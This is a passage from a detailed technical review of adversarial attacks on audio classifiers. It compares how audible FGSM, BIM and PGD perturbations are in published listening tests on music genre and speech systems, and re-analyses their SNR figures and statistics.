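of the signal's own. The SNR is 20 · log₁₀(1/0.116), or nearly 19 dB, and about 22 dB after resynthesis at redundancy 2.

By SNR, the logarithmic perturbation is only about 5 dB quieter than the linear one, but the difference is far larger in a pause. If the recording drops from 70 dB to 20 dB, the logarithmic perturbation also drops by 50 dB, from about 48 dB to −2 dB, which is below the threshold of hearing. The linear perturbation stays at about 50 dB. In the loudest cells, the logarithmic perturbation is the larger of the two. At a magnitude of 0.5, the logarithmic step changes the cell by about 0.06, six times as much as the linear step, but the strong sound at the same frequency and moment can mask the change.

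The signal should mask much of this noise, because the noise rises and falls with it. *Adaptation in auditory processing* reports that people can distinguish two levels about 1 dB apart over much of the audible range, so a 1 dB step is near the limit of what they notice and will probably be hard to hear. That limit is only a rough guide, because it describes the level of a whole sound. Moving thousands of separate cells up and down by 1 dB has little effect on the overall level, whereas raising all the high frequencies by 1 dB would make the recording slightly brighter.

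Resynthesis slightly weakens the link between the noise and the signal because it spreads part of each change into neighbouring cells, some of which may be empty. In the music experiment a frame lasted only 23 milliseconds, so noise that leaks from a loud frame into a pause arrives while the ear is still recovering from the loud sound.

A large enough step can still be audible on a logarithmic scale. If ε is 6 dB, or about 15 grey levels, a step up nearly doubles the magnitude and a step down halves it. The SNR before resynthesis is then only about 2 dB, so the perturbation is almost as strong as the music and masking is unlikely to hide it.

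An experiment on speech recognition somewhat supports the idea that placement matters. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) compares attacks that limit the total energy of the perturbation with one that uses a model of hearing to decide where to put it. The 25 participants judged the original recordings to be clean 82% of the time and the examples made with the hearing model to be clean 36% of the time. The hearing-model examples were still not inaudible, but they were much harder to detect than those made with an energy limit. The comparison isolates the effect of placement only if the perturbations had equal energy.

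### Linear and decibel displays

An attacker can compute a perturbation on one scale and display the result on another, which may affect whether anyone can see the change. The table shows how many grey levels brighter a cell gets when the attacker raises its value, for both attacks above and both ways of drawing the spectrogram.

| Original magnitude | 0.01 added, linear picture | 0.01 added, decibel picture | 1 dB added, linear picture | 1 dB added, decibel picture |
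|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.55 | 0.4 | 15.6 | 2.55 |
| 0.05 | 2.55 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.55 |
| 0.001 | 2.55 | 53 | 0.03 | 2.55 |

Each attack is invisible on its own scale, but the linear attack becomes obvious on a decibel picture. The quiet cell jumps from level 102, a dark grey, to about 155. By the *GreedyFool* formula, a viewer would notice a change of about 5 levels there. Quiet cells that the attacker moves down turn black. Where the recording is silent or nearly silent, the viewer would see a new, coarse speckle in much the same places where a listener would hear the hiss.

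The logarithmic attack is visible in the loud cells of a linear picture. The cell at 0.5 brightens by more than 15 levels, well above the threshold of about 3. Masking is most likely to hide this kind of change, so a perturbation may be easy to see but hard to hear.

A decibel picture is the better check of the two because it shows noise in the gaps. But it does not test audibility, because it shows a cell beside a loud note the same way as one in the middle of silence.

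Knowing that a perturbation is invisible therefore tells us little about how it sounds unless we also know ε and the scale of the picture. Koerich and colleagues give neither. If their magnitudes were linear, the perturbation would probably sound like a hiss that persists in quiet passages. If they were logarithmic, it would probably sound like a roughness that follows the music.

### Why FGSM tends to be noisier than BIM

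The two attacks in the music experiment, FGSM and BIM, can add different amounts of noise at the same ε. FGSM always takes the full step, so it adds nearly as much energy as the bound allows. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes this fixed step as a weakness because it prevents FGSM from using smaller perturbations within the bound.

BIM can change a cell by less than ε. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes ten steps of ε/10. A cell whose gradient keeps the same sign changes by ε, just as under FGSM. If the sign varies randomly from step to step, the steps partly cancel, and the change has on average a tenth of the energy it would have under FGSM. If half the cells keep the same sign and half vary randomly, the total energy is 55% of FGSM's, so the noise is 2.6 dB quieter.

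The attacker can make the perturbation even quieter by stopping early. Esmaeilpour and colleagues describe one version of BIM that stops as soon as the network makes an error and another that always completes a set number of steps. If the network errs after three of the ten steps, no cell has moved by more than 0.3ε, and the perturbation is about 10 dB quieter than FGSM's. This works only if the steps are small, but in their printed formula each step is as large as the bound, so the first step is the same as FGSM and stopping there makes the perturbation no quieter.

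BIM is cleaner than FGSM by most measurements. In the music experiment, its SNR was more than 5 dB higher. In *FoolHD*, Shamsabadi, Teixeira and colleagues (2020) compared the two attacks at the same ε on a system that identifies speakers, using 2,500 four-second clips and rating the results with software. BIM scored slightly better on PESQ, at 3.36 against 3.21. On a measure trained on human judgements of similarity, where 0 means identical and random noise scores about 5, BIM scored 1.05 and FGSM 1.29. These differences are small compared with the variation between clips. BIM also fooled the system with every clip, whereas FGSM fooled it with 64% of them.

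FGSM also added the most noise of several attacks in *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification* (2020). Its average SNR was −7.7 dB in one setting and −24.8 dB in another, so the perturbation was louder than the music. A much smaller ε made the perturbation quieter, but the attack then seldom succeeded. These SNRs therefore reflect the large ε that FGSM needed more than how its noise compares with that of other attacks at equal bounds.

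The advantage can disappear when an iterative attack runs for long enough. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020) attacked speech waveforms with FGSM and with 100 steps of PGD. At the same ε, both had an SNR of about 30 dB. PGD reduced the system's accuracy from 94% to zero and FGSM to 25%, so the extra computation made the attack stronger but not quieter. Jati and colleagues suggest that 20 to 30 steps may be enough to bring the perturbation to the limit of the permitted range.

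Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. Each of their PGD steps was ε/5, so a sample that started from its original value had eleven possible positions between −ε and +ε. If the steps were completely random, the sample would eventually be equally likely to be at any of these positions, and the average energy of the perturbation would be 40% of FGSM's, or 4 dB lower. In practice the gradient usually points more often in one direction, and over 100 steps even a slight bias moves most samples to −ε or +ε, where clipping stops them.

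An attacker can also try to minimize the noise directly. Jati and colleagues also tested Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than the largest error within a fixed bound. Its SNR was about 30 dB higher than that of FGSM or PGD, and it still reduced accuracy to 2%.

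## What did listeners hear in the FGSM and BIM experiment on music?

The first version of *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Koerich, Esmailpour and colleagues, 2019), posted online in October 2019, concluded that people cannot hear the difference between a clean recording and an attacked one. By the time Koerich and colleagues presented the work at a conference on neural networks in July 2020, they had played pairs of recordings to four people, and the final version concludes instead that people can hear the difference.

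### The attack on the classifiers

The experiment used the 1,000 clips of GTZAN, 100 for each genre, which Kereliuk and colleagues had attacked a few years earlier. Koerich and colleagues shuffled the clips and split them into groups of 340, 330 and 330. They trained a network on two groups, tested it on the third, and averaged the results over the three choices of test group.

They cut each clip into 21 five-second segments, starting 1.25 seconds apart, and the network classified each segment separately. The genre with the most votes became the prediction for the whole clip. One 2D network took STFT spectrograms as input, and another of the same design took mel spectrograms. The attacker had white-box access to both.

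| Input | Attack | Segments classified correctly | Clips classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| STFT | none | 67.09% | 75.84% |
| STFT | FGSM | 17.40% | 17.35% |
| STFT | BIM | 13.26% | 11.58% |
| Mel | none | 75.29% | 81.87% |
| Mel | FGSM | 21.52% | 19.32% |
| Mel | BIM | 15.38% | 12.09% |

Random guessing would be right a tenth of the time, so BIM left both networks little better than guessing. Voting across the 21 segments raises accuracy on clean clips because the correct segments outvote scattered mistakes. It doesn't help under attack because most of the segments are wrong.

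The accuracies on clean clips are probably too high. GTZAN contains duplicate recordings and often several clips by the same artist, so a network can do well on a test clip because its training data included that artist. When Kereliuk and colleagues removed 70 faulty files and grouped the clips so that no artist appeared in both training and testing, the share of clips their system recognised fell by more than 30 percentage points in most genres. Koerich and colleagues shuffled the clips at random, so some of the accuracy their attack removed may have come from recognising artists or duplicate recordings rather than genre. This doesn't affect what the perturbation sounds like.

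The 2D networks in all of these tests received the edited spectrograms directly, so fooling them did not require turning the spectrograms into sound. To test whether the attacks would survive as sound, Koerich and colleagues resynthesised the edited spectrograms and gave the waveforms to a 1D network that they had trained on the original audio and had not used to compute the perturbations. This network's accuracy fell from about 78% to 27.91% on audio from the FGSM attack and to about 33% on audio from the BIM attack.

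BIM did more damage than FGSM to the 2D networks but less to the 1D network. One possible reason is that BIM's repeated steps fit the perturbation more closely to the network used to compute it, so the attack loses more of its effect on a different network. Another is that the FGSM perturbation was louder, and enough noise of any kind makes a classifier less accurate.

The second explanation raises doubt about the whole transfer result, since random noise might have caused part of the drop in accuracy. In *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification*, Prinz and Flexer tested this for their own attack. White noise at an SNR of 42 dB lowered their network's accuracy only from 83.5% to 79%, while their targeted attacks at about the same SNR lowered it to 20% or less. Relative to the music, the FGSM perturbation in the genre experiment had more than 500 times the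 energy of that white noise. A 1D network might well lose more than a few points to random noise that strong, but a fall of 50 points seems a lot for noise alone.

### Two kinds of signal-to-noise ratio

Koerich and colleagues measured how loud the perturbations were after resynthesis. The final version gives very different figures from the first.

| Spectrogram | Attack | SNR in the 2019 version | SNR in the final version |
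|---|---|---|---|
| STFT | none | not given | over 90 dB |
| STFT | FGSM | 27.76 ± 1.72 dB | 14.62 ± 5.93 dB |
| STFT | BIM | 15.68 ± 2.59 dB | 20.19 ± 5.95 dB |
| Mel | none | not given | 8.71 ± 11.77 dB |
| Mel | FGSM | 23.26 ± 0.22 dB | 42.69 ± 9.45 dB |
| Mel | BIM | 23.63 ± 0.24 dB | 44.21 ± 9.90 dB |

The rows without an attack compare the original recording with the sound resynthesised from its clean spectrogram, so the "noise" is whatever resynthesis changed. In the other rows, the signal is the sound resynthesised from the clean spectrogram, and the noise is what the attack added.

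The distinction makes no practical difference for the STFT, because resynthesis with the original phases reproduced the recording with an error of less than 1/30,000 of its amplitude. In the final version, the FGSM perturbation averages 19% of the music's amplitude and the BIM perturbation 10%.

The mel figures for clean and attacked recordings measure different things, so the rise from under 9 dB to over 40 dB does not mean that the attack improved the recordings. If the music has an amplitude of 1, the resynthesis error at 8.71 dB has an amplitude of about 0.37, and the FGSM perturbation at 42.69 dB has an amplitude of about 0.007. The error has about 2,500 times the energy of the perturbation, so an attacked mel recording is about as far from the original as a clean one that has been through the same process.

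Koerich and colleagues call the mel figures misleading because the noisy resynthesis masks the perturbation. The noise is a good reason not to take 42 dB as a sign of a clean-sounding recording, but masking doesn't explain why the figure is so high, because the SNR formula doesn't account for it. If the clean and attacked versions carry the same resynthesis error, the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the remaining perturbation is small.

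The error cancels only if Griffin-Lim arrives at almost the same phases both times. The difference between two unrelated waveforms of equal power has twice the power of either, which would give an SNR of −3 dB. An SNR above 40 dB means that either the two versions started from the same phases and stayed close, or Koerich and colleagues isolated the perturbation in some other way. Some of the error behind the 8.71 dB figure may also be harmless, because Griffin-Lim can return a waveform with the right magnitudes and the wrong phases, and a sample-by-sample comparison counts every phase error as noise, even one that listeners would barely notice.

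The change between versions is harder to explain. Both versions give the same formula and the same accuracy under the BIM attack on mel spectrograms, 12.09%, which suggests that the attacks were the same. Yet in the final version the FGSM perturbation of the STFT is 13 dB louder, a factor of 20 in energy, while the mel perturbations are about 20 dB quieter. BIM also went from 12 dB noisier than FGSM to more than 5 dB quieter. The final figures are the ones to use, since they went through review and match what the listeners reported, but they only weakly support the idea that BIM is the quieter attack.

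### Was the spectrogram linear or logarithmic?

Koerich and colleagues give neither ε nor the scale of the magnitudes, so one can only estimate the size of the FGSM step from the SNR. The estimates here use the assumptions of the earlier worked example, in which the root mean square of the cells was 5% of the peak. In a picture with a linear scale, an SNR of 14.62 dB corresponds to a step of about 2.4 grey levels if the whole perturbation survived resynthesis, and about 3.4 if half of its energy did. In a picture with a decibel scale covering 100 dB, the same SNR corresponds to a step of 1.6 to 2.3 dB, or 4 to 6 grey levels.

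The linear step is at or near the limit of what a viewer could see against mid-grey, and the decibel step is a little above it. Both would be hard to spot in the fine texture of a music spectrogram. The reported SNR is therefore roughly what to expect from a perturbation that is invisible in the picture, and it need not mean that the attack was unusually clumsy.

The spread of the SNRs is also slight evidence that the step was applied to linear magnitudes rather than decibels. With a fixed linear step, the SNR rises and falls with the loudness of the music, so ±5.93 dB is a plausible spread for songs from ten genres, whereas a fixed step in decibels should give nearly the same SNR for every clip. But the 2019 version has a spread of only 1.72 dB, which fits decibels better, and in either version the spread may be between the three test groups instead of between clips.

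Koerich and colleagues put several pairs of clean and attacked recordings online. For an STFT pair, subtracting the clean waveform from the attacked one isolates the perturbation. If the perturbation stays equally loud when the music gets quieter, the spectrogram magnitudes were probably linear.

### Four listeners and a pair of desktop speakers

Koerich and colleagues recruited four people, some of them experts, and played them the pairs of clean and attacked recordings through a desktop computer's speakers. On average, the listeners noticed a difference in all of the pairs. Most described the difference as a "small background noise".

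Koerich and colleagues call the result disappointing and the experiment very limited. They add that the noise was far from changing the genre a listener would perceive. That seems to be their own judgment of the listeners' remarks, as they do not mention asking anyone to name a genre, but it is hard to doubt because faint hiss does not change a song's genre.

The phrase "on average" is puzzling, because if all four listeners heard a difference every time, there was nothing to average. Koerich and colleagues may mean that most of the listeners heard a difference in every pair, in which case some may have answered "same". They do not say how many pairs they played, so the result could rest on four answers or on a hundred.

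They also don't say which attack or which kind of spectrogram the pairs came from. If the clean version of a mel recording was the untouched original, the Griffin-Lim artifacts alone would have been enough to tell the two apart. If both versions had been through Griffin-Lim, the listener would have had to detect a perturbation with less than 1% of the music's amplitude, beneath a much larger error. Either way, an answer of "different" would not be good evidence that the attack on a mel spectrogram is audible.

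The listeners described a small background noise, which suggests that they heard the STFT recordings. Applying FGSM to an STFT spectrogram and resynthesising it with the original phases should produce a faint, steady noise. Griffin-Lim produces a hollow, smeared sound that few people would describe as a small background noise.

### Did they hear the noise or expect it?

Koerich and colleagues do not report testing listeners on identical pairs, so we can't tell how often listeners reported differences that weren't there. Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022) found such false alarms with speech in *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples*. They gave 35 people 30 pairs of recordings, 9 of them identical, and let them replay each pair as often as they liked. Ten people heard a difference in one of the identical pairs, and no pair with an adversarially altered recording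 got more than ten such answers.

The identical pair shows that those ten answers could just as well be mistakes. If Lin and colleagues had used only attacked pairs, they might have concluded that an attentive minority heard the changes.

Random mistakes at that rate would not explain the result on music, because all four listeners would have to be wrong together about one pair after another. If each has a 29% chance of imagining a difference, and they make their mistakes independently, all four will be wrong about a given pair less than 1% of the time.

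A shared expectation that every pair must differ could still explain the result, since it would push all the answers toward "different". Koerich and colleagues do not report what they told the listeners. Playing the clips in random order does not prevent this bias, because it only hides which clip was attacked, and the listeners did not have to identify that clip.

There are still good reasons to believe the listeners. Most of them gave the same description of the difference, and it fits the perturbation. If they had merely assumed there was a difference, they would have had to guess what it was. The listening conditions also made a faint hiss harder to hear, since a computer's fan and the sounds of the room can cover it, and headphones would probably have made it clearer than the speakers did. Finally, the result went against what Koerich and colleagues had already written and evidently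 hoped to find, so they had little reason to encourage it.

It would be surprising if nobody could hear a perturbation with a fifth of the music's amplitude. Kereliuk and colleagues could hear the distortion in their own GTZAN examples, even though those perturbations were quieter on average than the ones in the final version here.

The evidence that listeners could hear BIM's changes is weaker. BIM's perturbation has less than a third of the energy of FGSM's, and if the listeners heard mostly FGSM recordings, we can learn little about BIM from their answers. Koerich and colleagues' statement covers all of the pairs, but without a count for each attack, we can't tell whether BIM was easy to hear, barely audible or hardly tested.

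Four people are also too few to show how common the ability is. Suppose they were a random sample of listeners and all four did hear the perturbation. That would still happen about 5% of the time if only 47% of people could hear it. The test supports the claim that some people can hear the attack on ordinary equipment, but not that nearly everyone can.

### From "not perceived" to "distinguishable"

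In the introduction to the 2019 version, Koerich and colleagues claimed that the resynthesised recordings were "perceptually similar" to the clean ones, because most people would not perceive the perturbations. In the conclusion, they wrote that it was impossible for humans to hear the difference. They based both claims on a rule from earlier work rather than on a listening test. The rule was that noise at least 20 dB below the signal is imperceptible, and they argued that the attacked recordings met it.

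One of the four sets, the recordings attacked with BIM through the STFT, fell below the 20 dB threshold, with a mean SNR of 15.68 dB in the same version's measurements. By the rule Koerich and colleagues had adopted, these perturbations should have been audible, yet the conclusion describes the STFT recordings as above 20 dB.

According to the conclusion of the final version, the STFT recordings have SNRs between 14 and 20 dB, and people can distinguish the attacked recordings from the clean ones. This contradicts the claim that most people would not notice the perturbation. It is compatible with the claim of similarity if that means only that the two recordings sound much alike. A listener may hear a faint hiss in one recording and still recognise the same song, band and genre in both.

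The attacked song still sounds like blues to anyone who listens, so the genre classifier is wrong to call it something else, and in that sense the adversarial example works. But the perturbation is not hidden in the sound as it is in the spectrogram. In the final version of their paper, Koerich and colleagues still say that the perturbations are visually imperceptible, but they no longer claim that they can't be heard.

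### Later experiments on music

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this listening test since 2020, and later work on music has mostly used other approaches. A convincing repeat would use STFT recordings with the original phases, include identical pairs or an ABX procedure, and report FGSM and BIM separately at a stated ε.

In the attack on instrument recognition mentioned above, Prinz and Flexer also used FGSM and PGD, but they added the perturbation directly to the waveform to avoid having to keep an edited spectrogram consistent with a real sound. Most of their recordings were of single instruments and voices, and they point out that a perturbation is easier to hear in these than in a full song. They judged how noticeable the changes were from SNRs and published examples.

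The forced-choice study by Liu and colleagues had far more listeners (200) and took some of its music from GTZAN. Its perturbations were random noise, shifts of pitch and speed, and compression of the loudness range, with strengths chosen to imitate attacks. The study did not use a network to compute them, and noise that follows a network's gradient may not sound like random noise of the same strength.

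Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a second test in *MAIA*, which introduces an attack that regenerates the most influential passages of a recording instead of adding noise throughout. For comparison, they also attacked a genre classifier on GTZAN with PGD, a close relative of BIM, using at most ten steps. They asked 100 people to rate how noticeable the changes were, from 1 (highly noticeable) to 5 (no perceivable difference).

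PGD scored 3.2 on average. The new attack scored 3.8 with white-box access, and the lowest score, 2.5, went to an attack without that access. Liu and colleagues do not report a score for unaltered recordings, so it is unclear how close to 5 those would have come. But listeners who heard no changes would have had no reason to rate one attack above another, so the 1.3-point gap between the best and worst attacks suggests that they were responding to something in the sound.

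Their results call for some caution, because they report that PGD caused errors on 84.6% of the test clips but also that the classifier was still right on 55.1% of clips after the attack, which cannot both be true of the same clips. They also don't describe turning an edited spectrogram back into sound, so the PGD listening score may not apply to perturbations made that way. Still, 100 people rated an iterative gradient attack on the same collection of music near the middle of the scale, which agrees better with the four listeners than with the claim that nobody can hear the difference.

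## Why did listening tests on speech find almost no audible difference?

Between 2017 and 2019, four groups of researchers attacked speech systems and played the altered speech to listeners in an ABX test or a close variant. Listeners were right in 48% to 54% of trials, about what they would get by guessing (50%), and all four groups concluded that people could not tell the attacked speech from the original. The four people in the music test said they heard a difference in every pair, and anyone who could do that in these speech tests would have scored close to 100%.

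### Four tests with a forced choice

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, attacked a network that turns speech into text. The usual measure of such a system is its word error rate, which is the number of words it inserts, leaves out or replaces, divided by the length of the correct text. An attacker can't use gradients to raise this rate directly because it changes in jumps. The Houdini loss multiplies the error by a probability that varies smoothly with the scores the network gives to the correct and the predicted transcripts. With ε at 0.05, this loss produced a word error rate 2.3 times as high as the usual training loss did, so an attacker can do the same damage with a smaller perturbation.

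The network took spectrograms as input. For the ABX test, Cisse and colleagues made 100 attacked clips and recruited about 100 people, with at least nine judging each clip. Listeners were right 53.73% of the time. The paper doesn't explain how the edited spectrograms were turned into sound. The researchers must have had waveforms, because they also played attacked clips to a phone running Google Voice, which transcribed them badly. The paper also doesn't give the perturbation size, ε, for the clips in the listening test. Elsewhere in the paper, ε ranges from 0.05 to 0.3, which on a linear scale changes the loudness of the perturbation by more than 15 dB. We therefore know that people found these 100 clips hard to tell from the originals, but not how large the edits were or how they were converted to sound.

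Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018), three of whom also worked on the previous test, attacked a network that decides whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker. In *Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, they applied FGSM to 65-band mel spectrograms with an ε between 0.2 and 0.3, and don't mention taking a logarithm. Eight people listened to each of 50 pairs and matched X correctly 54% of the time. Both clips in a pair had been through Griffin-Lim, so listeners could not use a hollow sound to pick out the attacked one.

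Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, attacked detectors that protect speaker verification from synthetic or converted voices. They applied PGD with ε = 5 to the log power spectrum (power is magnitude squared) and resynthesised the audio with the original phases. Five people each heard 50 pairs of clips, with one clip from each pair as the reference, and said which of the two sounded more like the reference. They were right in 121 of 250 trials (48.4%).

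*Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector Based Speaker Verification Systems* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) reports the last test. These systems are an older kind of speaker verification that uses a statistical model to condense each recording into 400 numbers, then compares those numbers. The attack applied FGSM with ε = 1 to log power spectra, again with the original phases. Eight listeners each judged 50 pairs and got 206 of 400 answers right (51.5%).

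| Test | Spectrogram | Attack and ε | Phases | Frame and step | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisse and colleagues | scale not stated | Houdini, ε not stated | not stated | 25 ms, 10 ms | 2.5 |
| Kreuk and colleagues | 65 mel bands | FGSM, 0.2 to 0.3 | Griffin-Lim | 64 ms, 4 ms | 16 |
| Liu and colleagues | log power | PGD, 5 | original | 108 ms, 8.1 ms | 13 |
| Li and colleagues | log power | FGSM, 1 | original | 8 ms, 4 ms | 2 |
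| Music test | scale not stated | FGSM and BIM, ε not stated | original for STFT, Griffin-Lim for mel | 23 ms, 12 ms | 2 |

The 108 ms in the third row assumes 16,000 samples a second, the usual rate for this kind of speech data.

### Do the scores differ from guessing?

If listeners cannot hear a difference, each answer is a guess with a 50% chance of being correct. In 400 guesses, the number of correct answers averages 200, with a standard deviation of √400/2, or 10. The listeners in the test by Kreuk and colleagues gave about 216 correct answers, or 54%. Guessers would do at least that well in about 6% of experiments of this size. This percentage is the one-sided p-value, and it is slightly above the conventional 5% threshold for significance.

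The Houdini result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 900 trials, guessing would give an average of 450 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 15. The listeners' score of 53.73% is about 34 answers above that average. Guessers would do that well in only about 1% of experiments, or about 2.5% in a two-sided test, which also counts scores equally far below 50%. Yet Cisse and colleagues write that the clips are not statistically significantly distinguishable, and they don't name the test they used. If they treated the 100 clips as 100 trials, they would have got a p-value of about 0.24, but that ignores most of the answers. The true number of trials was probably a little above 900, since no whole number of correct answers out of 900 comes to 53.73%.

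All of this assumes that the trials are independent. For people who hear no difference, this is safe if the experimenter draws X afresh for every trial, because even someone who always answers "A" will be right at random. If the experimenter draws X once for each pair and plays the same sequence to everyone, a shared habit, such as favouring the clip heard last, can push many answers in the same direction and make the p-values too small. None of the papers reports which method was used.

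| Test | Trials | Correct | One-sided p | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisse and colleagues | about 900 | 53.7% | 0.01 | 50.5% to 57% |
| Kreuk and colleagues | 400 | 54% | 0.06 | 49% to 59% |
| Li and colleagues | 400 | 51.5% | 0.29 | 47% to 56% |
| Liu and colleagues | 250 | 48.4% | 0.72 | 42% to 55% |

The p-values and ranges are recalculations from the published percentages. They do not show that one attack was harder to hear than another, because chance alone would easily have spread the scores this widely if the true rate had been about 53% in all four experiments.

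The smallest test, in which five people answered 48.4% of 250 trials correctly, was the least able to detect a difference. Its result is good evidence against a plainly audible perturbation but weak evidence against a faint one. With 250 trials, listeners need at least 139 correct answers for a significant result. If their true rate of correct answers were 54%, they would fall short about two times in three, and at 58% they would still fall short one time in five.

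A score just above 50% is easier to interpret as the share of trials in which the listener heard a difference. If listeners always answer correctly when they hear the difference and guess when they don't, someone who hears it in 8 trials out of 100 gets those 8 right plus about half of the other 92, or 54 in total. In general, if c is the share of correct answers, the share of trials in which the difference was heard is 2c − 1. That gives 8% for the test with mel spectrograms, between 7% and 8% for Houdini, 3% for the older speaker verification system and nothing for the fake-speech detector. Even at 59% correct, the top of the widest plausible range, the share is only 18%. So the gap between speech and music is real, unless the music listeners imagined the differences they reported.

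The averages may hide large differences between listeners. If seven of eight listeners guess and the eighth is right 82% of the time, the group scores 54%. The eighth listener would get 41 of 50 pairs right, and someone guessing would do that well only about three times in a million. That would mean one person reliably hears a perturbation that most people miss. But the group could also score 54% if everyone heard the perturbation occasionally. None of the four papers gives individual scores, so either is possible.

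A score near 50% can also mean that the listeners were tired, had poor equipment or weren't trying. Experimenters can check for this by mixing in a few pairs with an obvious difference and seeing who misses them. None of the four papers mentions such pairs or describes the headphones or speakers. These omissions matter most for the Houdini test, where about 100 people did about nine trials each, roughly 900 in total. If half of them had clicked at random, the other half would have heard the difference about twice as often as the average suggests.

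### How strong were the perturbations?

None of the papers reports an SNR for the clips that people heard, so it has to be estimated from ε. This isn't possible for Kreuk and colleagues' test, because a step of 0.2 in a mel band may be large or tiny depending on how the software scales the waveform. It is easier for the two tests on log power spectra, where a fixed step multiplies or divides the magnitude by a fixed factor. But that factor depends on the kind of logarithm, which neither paper states. An ε of 5 means 5 dB if the features are in decibels, but nearly 22 dB if they are natural logarithms of the power.

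The table gives figures for both readings, assuming that the attacker moves every cell by the full ε, raising half of them and lowering the other half, and that the signs of the changes are uncorrelated. Raising a magnitude by a given number of decibels adds more than lowering it by the same number removes, so large steps also make the whole clip louder. The noise figures are relative to the speech at its new volume.

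| Test | Unit of ε | Size of step | Noise below the speech | Rise in volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | decibels | 1 dB | 22 dB | under 0.1 dB |
| Li and colleagues | natural log | 4.3 dB | 10 dB | 1 dB |
| Liu and colleagues | decibels | 5 dB | 17 dB | 1.4 dB |
| Liu and colleagues | natural log | 22 dB | 11 dB | 16 dB |

The last row is hard to believe, because all five listeners would easily have matched X if one clip in each pair had been 16 dB louder. Either the unit was not the natural logarithm or someone evened out the volume before the test. Decibels fit the listeners' answers better. PGD may also change many cells by less than the full 5 dB, which would make the perturbation quieter than the table suggests.

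If the unit was the decibel, these perturbations were not much quieter than those in the music test, where the mean SNR was about 15 dB for FGSM and 20 dB for BIM. In that case, loudness alone would explain little of the difference in results.

This reading is hard to square with Li and colleagues' report that at ε = 20 people can hear "a small noise" but still recognise the speaker. A change of 20 dB multiplies or divides every magnitude by ten, which by the same calculation leaves the noise only about 3 dB below the speech, too loud to be called small. Their unit may therefore be smaller than a decibel, or the software may weaken the edit when converting it to sound. In either case the perturbation at ε = 1 would have been very faint, and a score of 51.5% would be unsurprising.

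The unit could be checked in the code, which both groups promised or published. For the fake-speech detector, though, the code might not show which unit the paper used. According to the notes for *advdefensecm*, a later defence listed on Ecosyste.ms and built on Liu and colleagues' code, the original implementation can differ slightly from the paper.

### Did the clips that people heard also fool the system?

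An inaudible perturbation is of little use to an attacker if it no longer works once turned into sound. Li and colleagues measured success by the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a speaker verification system is set to wrongly accept impostors as often as it wrongly rejects the right speaker. When the edited spectrogram went straight into the system, a perturbation of strength ε = 1 raised the rate from 10% to nearly 100%. When the spectrogram was turned into sound and tested on a similar system that used different features, the same ε raised the rate only from 7.2% to 13.8%. Reaching 50% took ε = 5, but the listening test included nothing stronger than ε = 1.

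Some of that loss comes from the change of features rather than from resynthesis, and the experiment does not separate the two. Either way, the listening test covered a strength at which the attack did little damage once it was turned back into sound, and no formal test covered the strengths that did serious damage.

One example on the web page that accompanies the paper, *Adversarial Samples from "Adversarial Attack on GMM i-vector based Speaker Verification Systems"*, follows a single impostor through the range. The system under direct attack accepted him or her at ε = 0.3. The system with different features held out until ε = 5. A third system, built on a neural network, gave way only at ε = 20, the strength at which the researchers themselves could hear noise, and at 30 and 50 it rejected the impostor again. (The researchers suggest that a very large perturbation stops working as an attack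 and becomes mere noise.)

The mel-spectrogram attack was also weaker after the edited features were turned back into sound. When fed directly to the network, the features cut its accuracy from about 85% to 37.5% on one speech dataset and from 84% to 24% on another. The resynthesised clips cut the accuracy of two other networks from 82% to 59% and from 81% to 62%. These losses are still substantial, and Kreuk and colleagues report that the share of impostors accepted rose to 46% in both cases.

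The result most favourable to a hidden attack came from the test on the fake-speech detector. Listeners heard clips made with ε = 5, the largest value in the experiments, at which PGD raised the detector's equal error rate from 3.9% to 93%. An error rate above 50% means that the detector was wrong more often than right. Liu and colleagues say they turned the perturbed features back into waveforms for the attack, so the error rate and the listening score appear to have been measured on the same kind of sound. Unfortunately, this test had the fewest trials.

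### Why might the music listeners have heard more?

The music and speech tests differ in at least five ways, and no published experiment has tested these differences one at a time. Any explanation of why the results differ is therefore a hypothesis, though some fit the four speech results better than others.

Noise from a logarithmic step is easier to mask than the steady hiss from a linear one. In the two speech tests that used logarithmic features, listeners were right in 327 of 650 trials, or 50.3%, against about 53.8% in the two tests that mention no logarithm. The difference is in the expected direction, but chance would produce one at least as large, in either direction, about one time in seven. If the other two attacks were on linear spectrograms, their scores of 54% show that a linear step can also be hard to hear when it is small enough. The music test doesn't state its scale, so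 comparing it with the speech tests means guessing its scale as well as the scale of two of the speech tests.

Another possible explanation is that heavily overlapping frames remove more of a perturbation during resynthesis, provided that its signs are uncorrelated. By that rule, the loss is about 3 dB in the music test, 4 dB for Houdini and 11 dB for the fake-speech detector. Kreuk's redundancy of 16 would give 12 dB, but the rule doesn't hold for mel spectrograms resynthesised with Griffin-Lim. Kreuk and colleagues chose the short step between frames because it gave a better reconstruction, so it probably also reduced the artifacts.

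An extra loss of 8 dB is enough to make an obvious hiss only marginally audible. But the test by Li and colleagues speaks against the averaging of overlapping frames as the main cause. Its redundancy was about 2, the same as in the music test, and it used FGSM and the original phases, yet its listeners did no better than those in the other speech tests. An attacker also gains only so much from overlap, because any part of the perturbation that resynthesis removes from the sound is also lost from the attack. The damage to the fake-speech detector suggests that much of the perturbation in Li and colleagues' test survived, perhaps because neighbouring cells tended to change together.

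Frame length may also matter. Resynthesis spreads each edit over a whole frame, so with 108 ms frames some noise can reach a tenth of a second into a pause or arrive just before a word. With 8 ms frames, the noise stays within a few milliseconds of the sound that masks it. This would favour Li's attack over the one on music, which used 23 ms frames, but it would count against Liu's, whose listeners had the lowest score of all.

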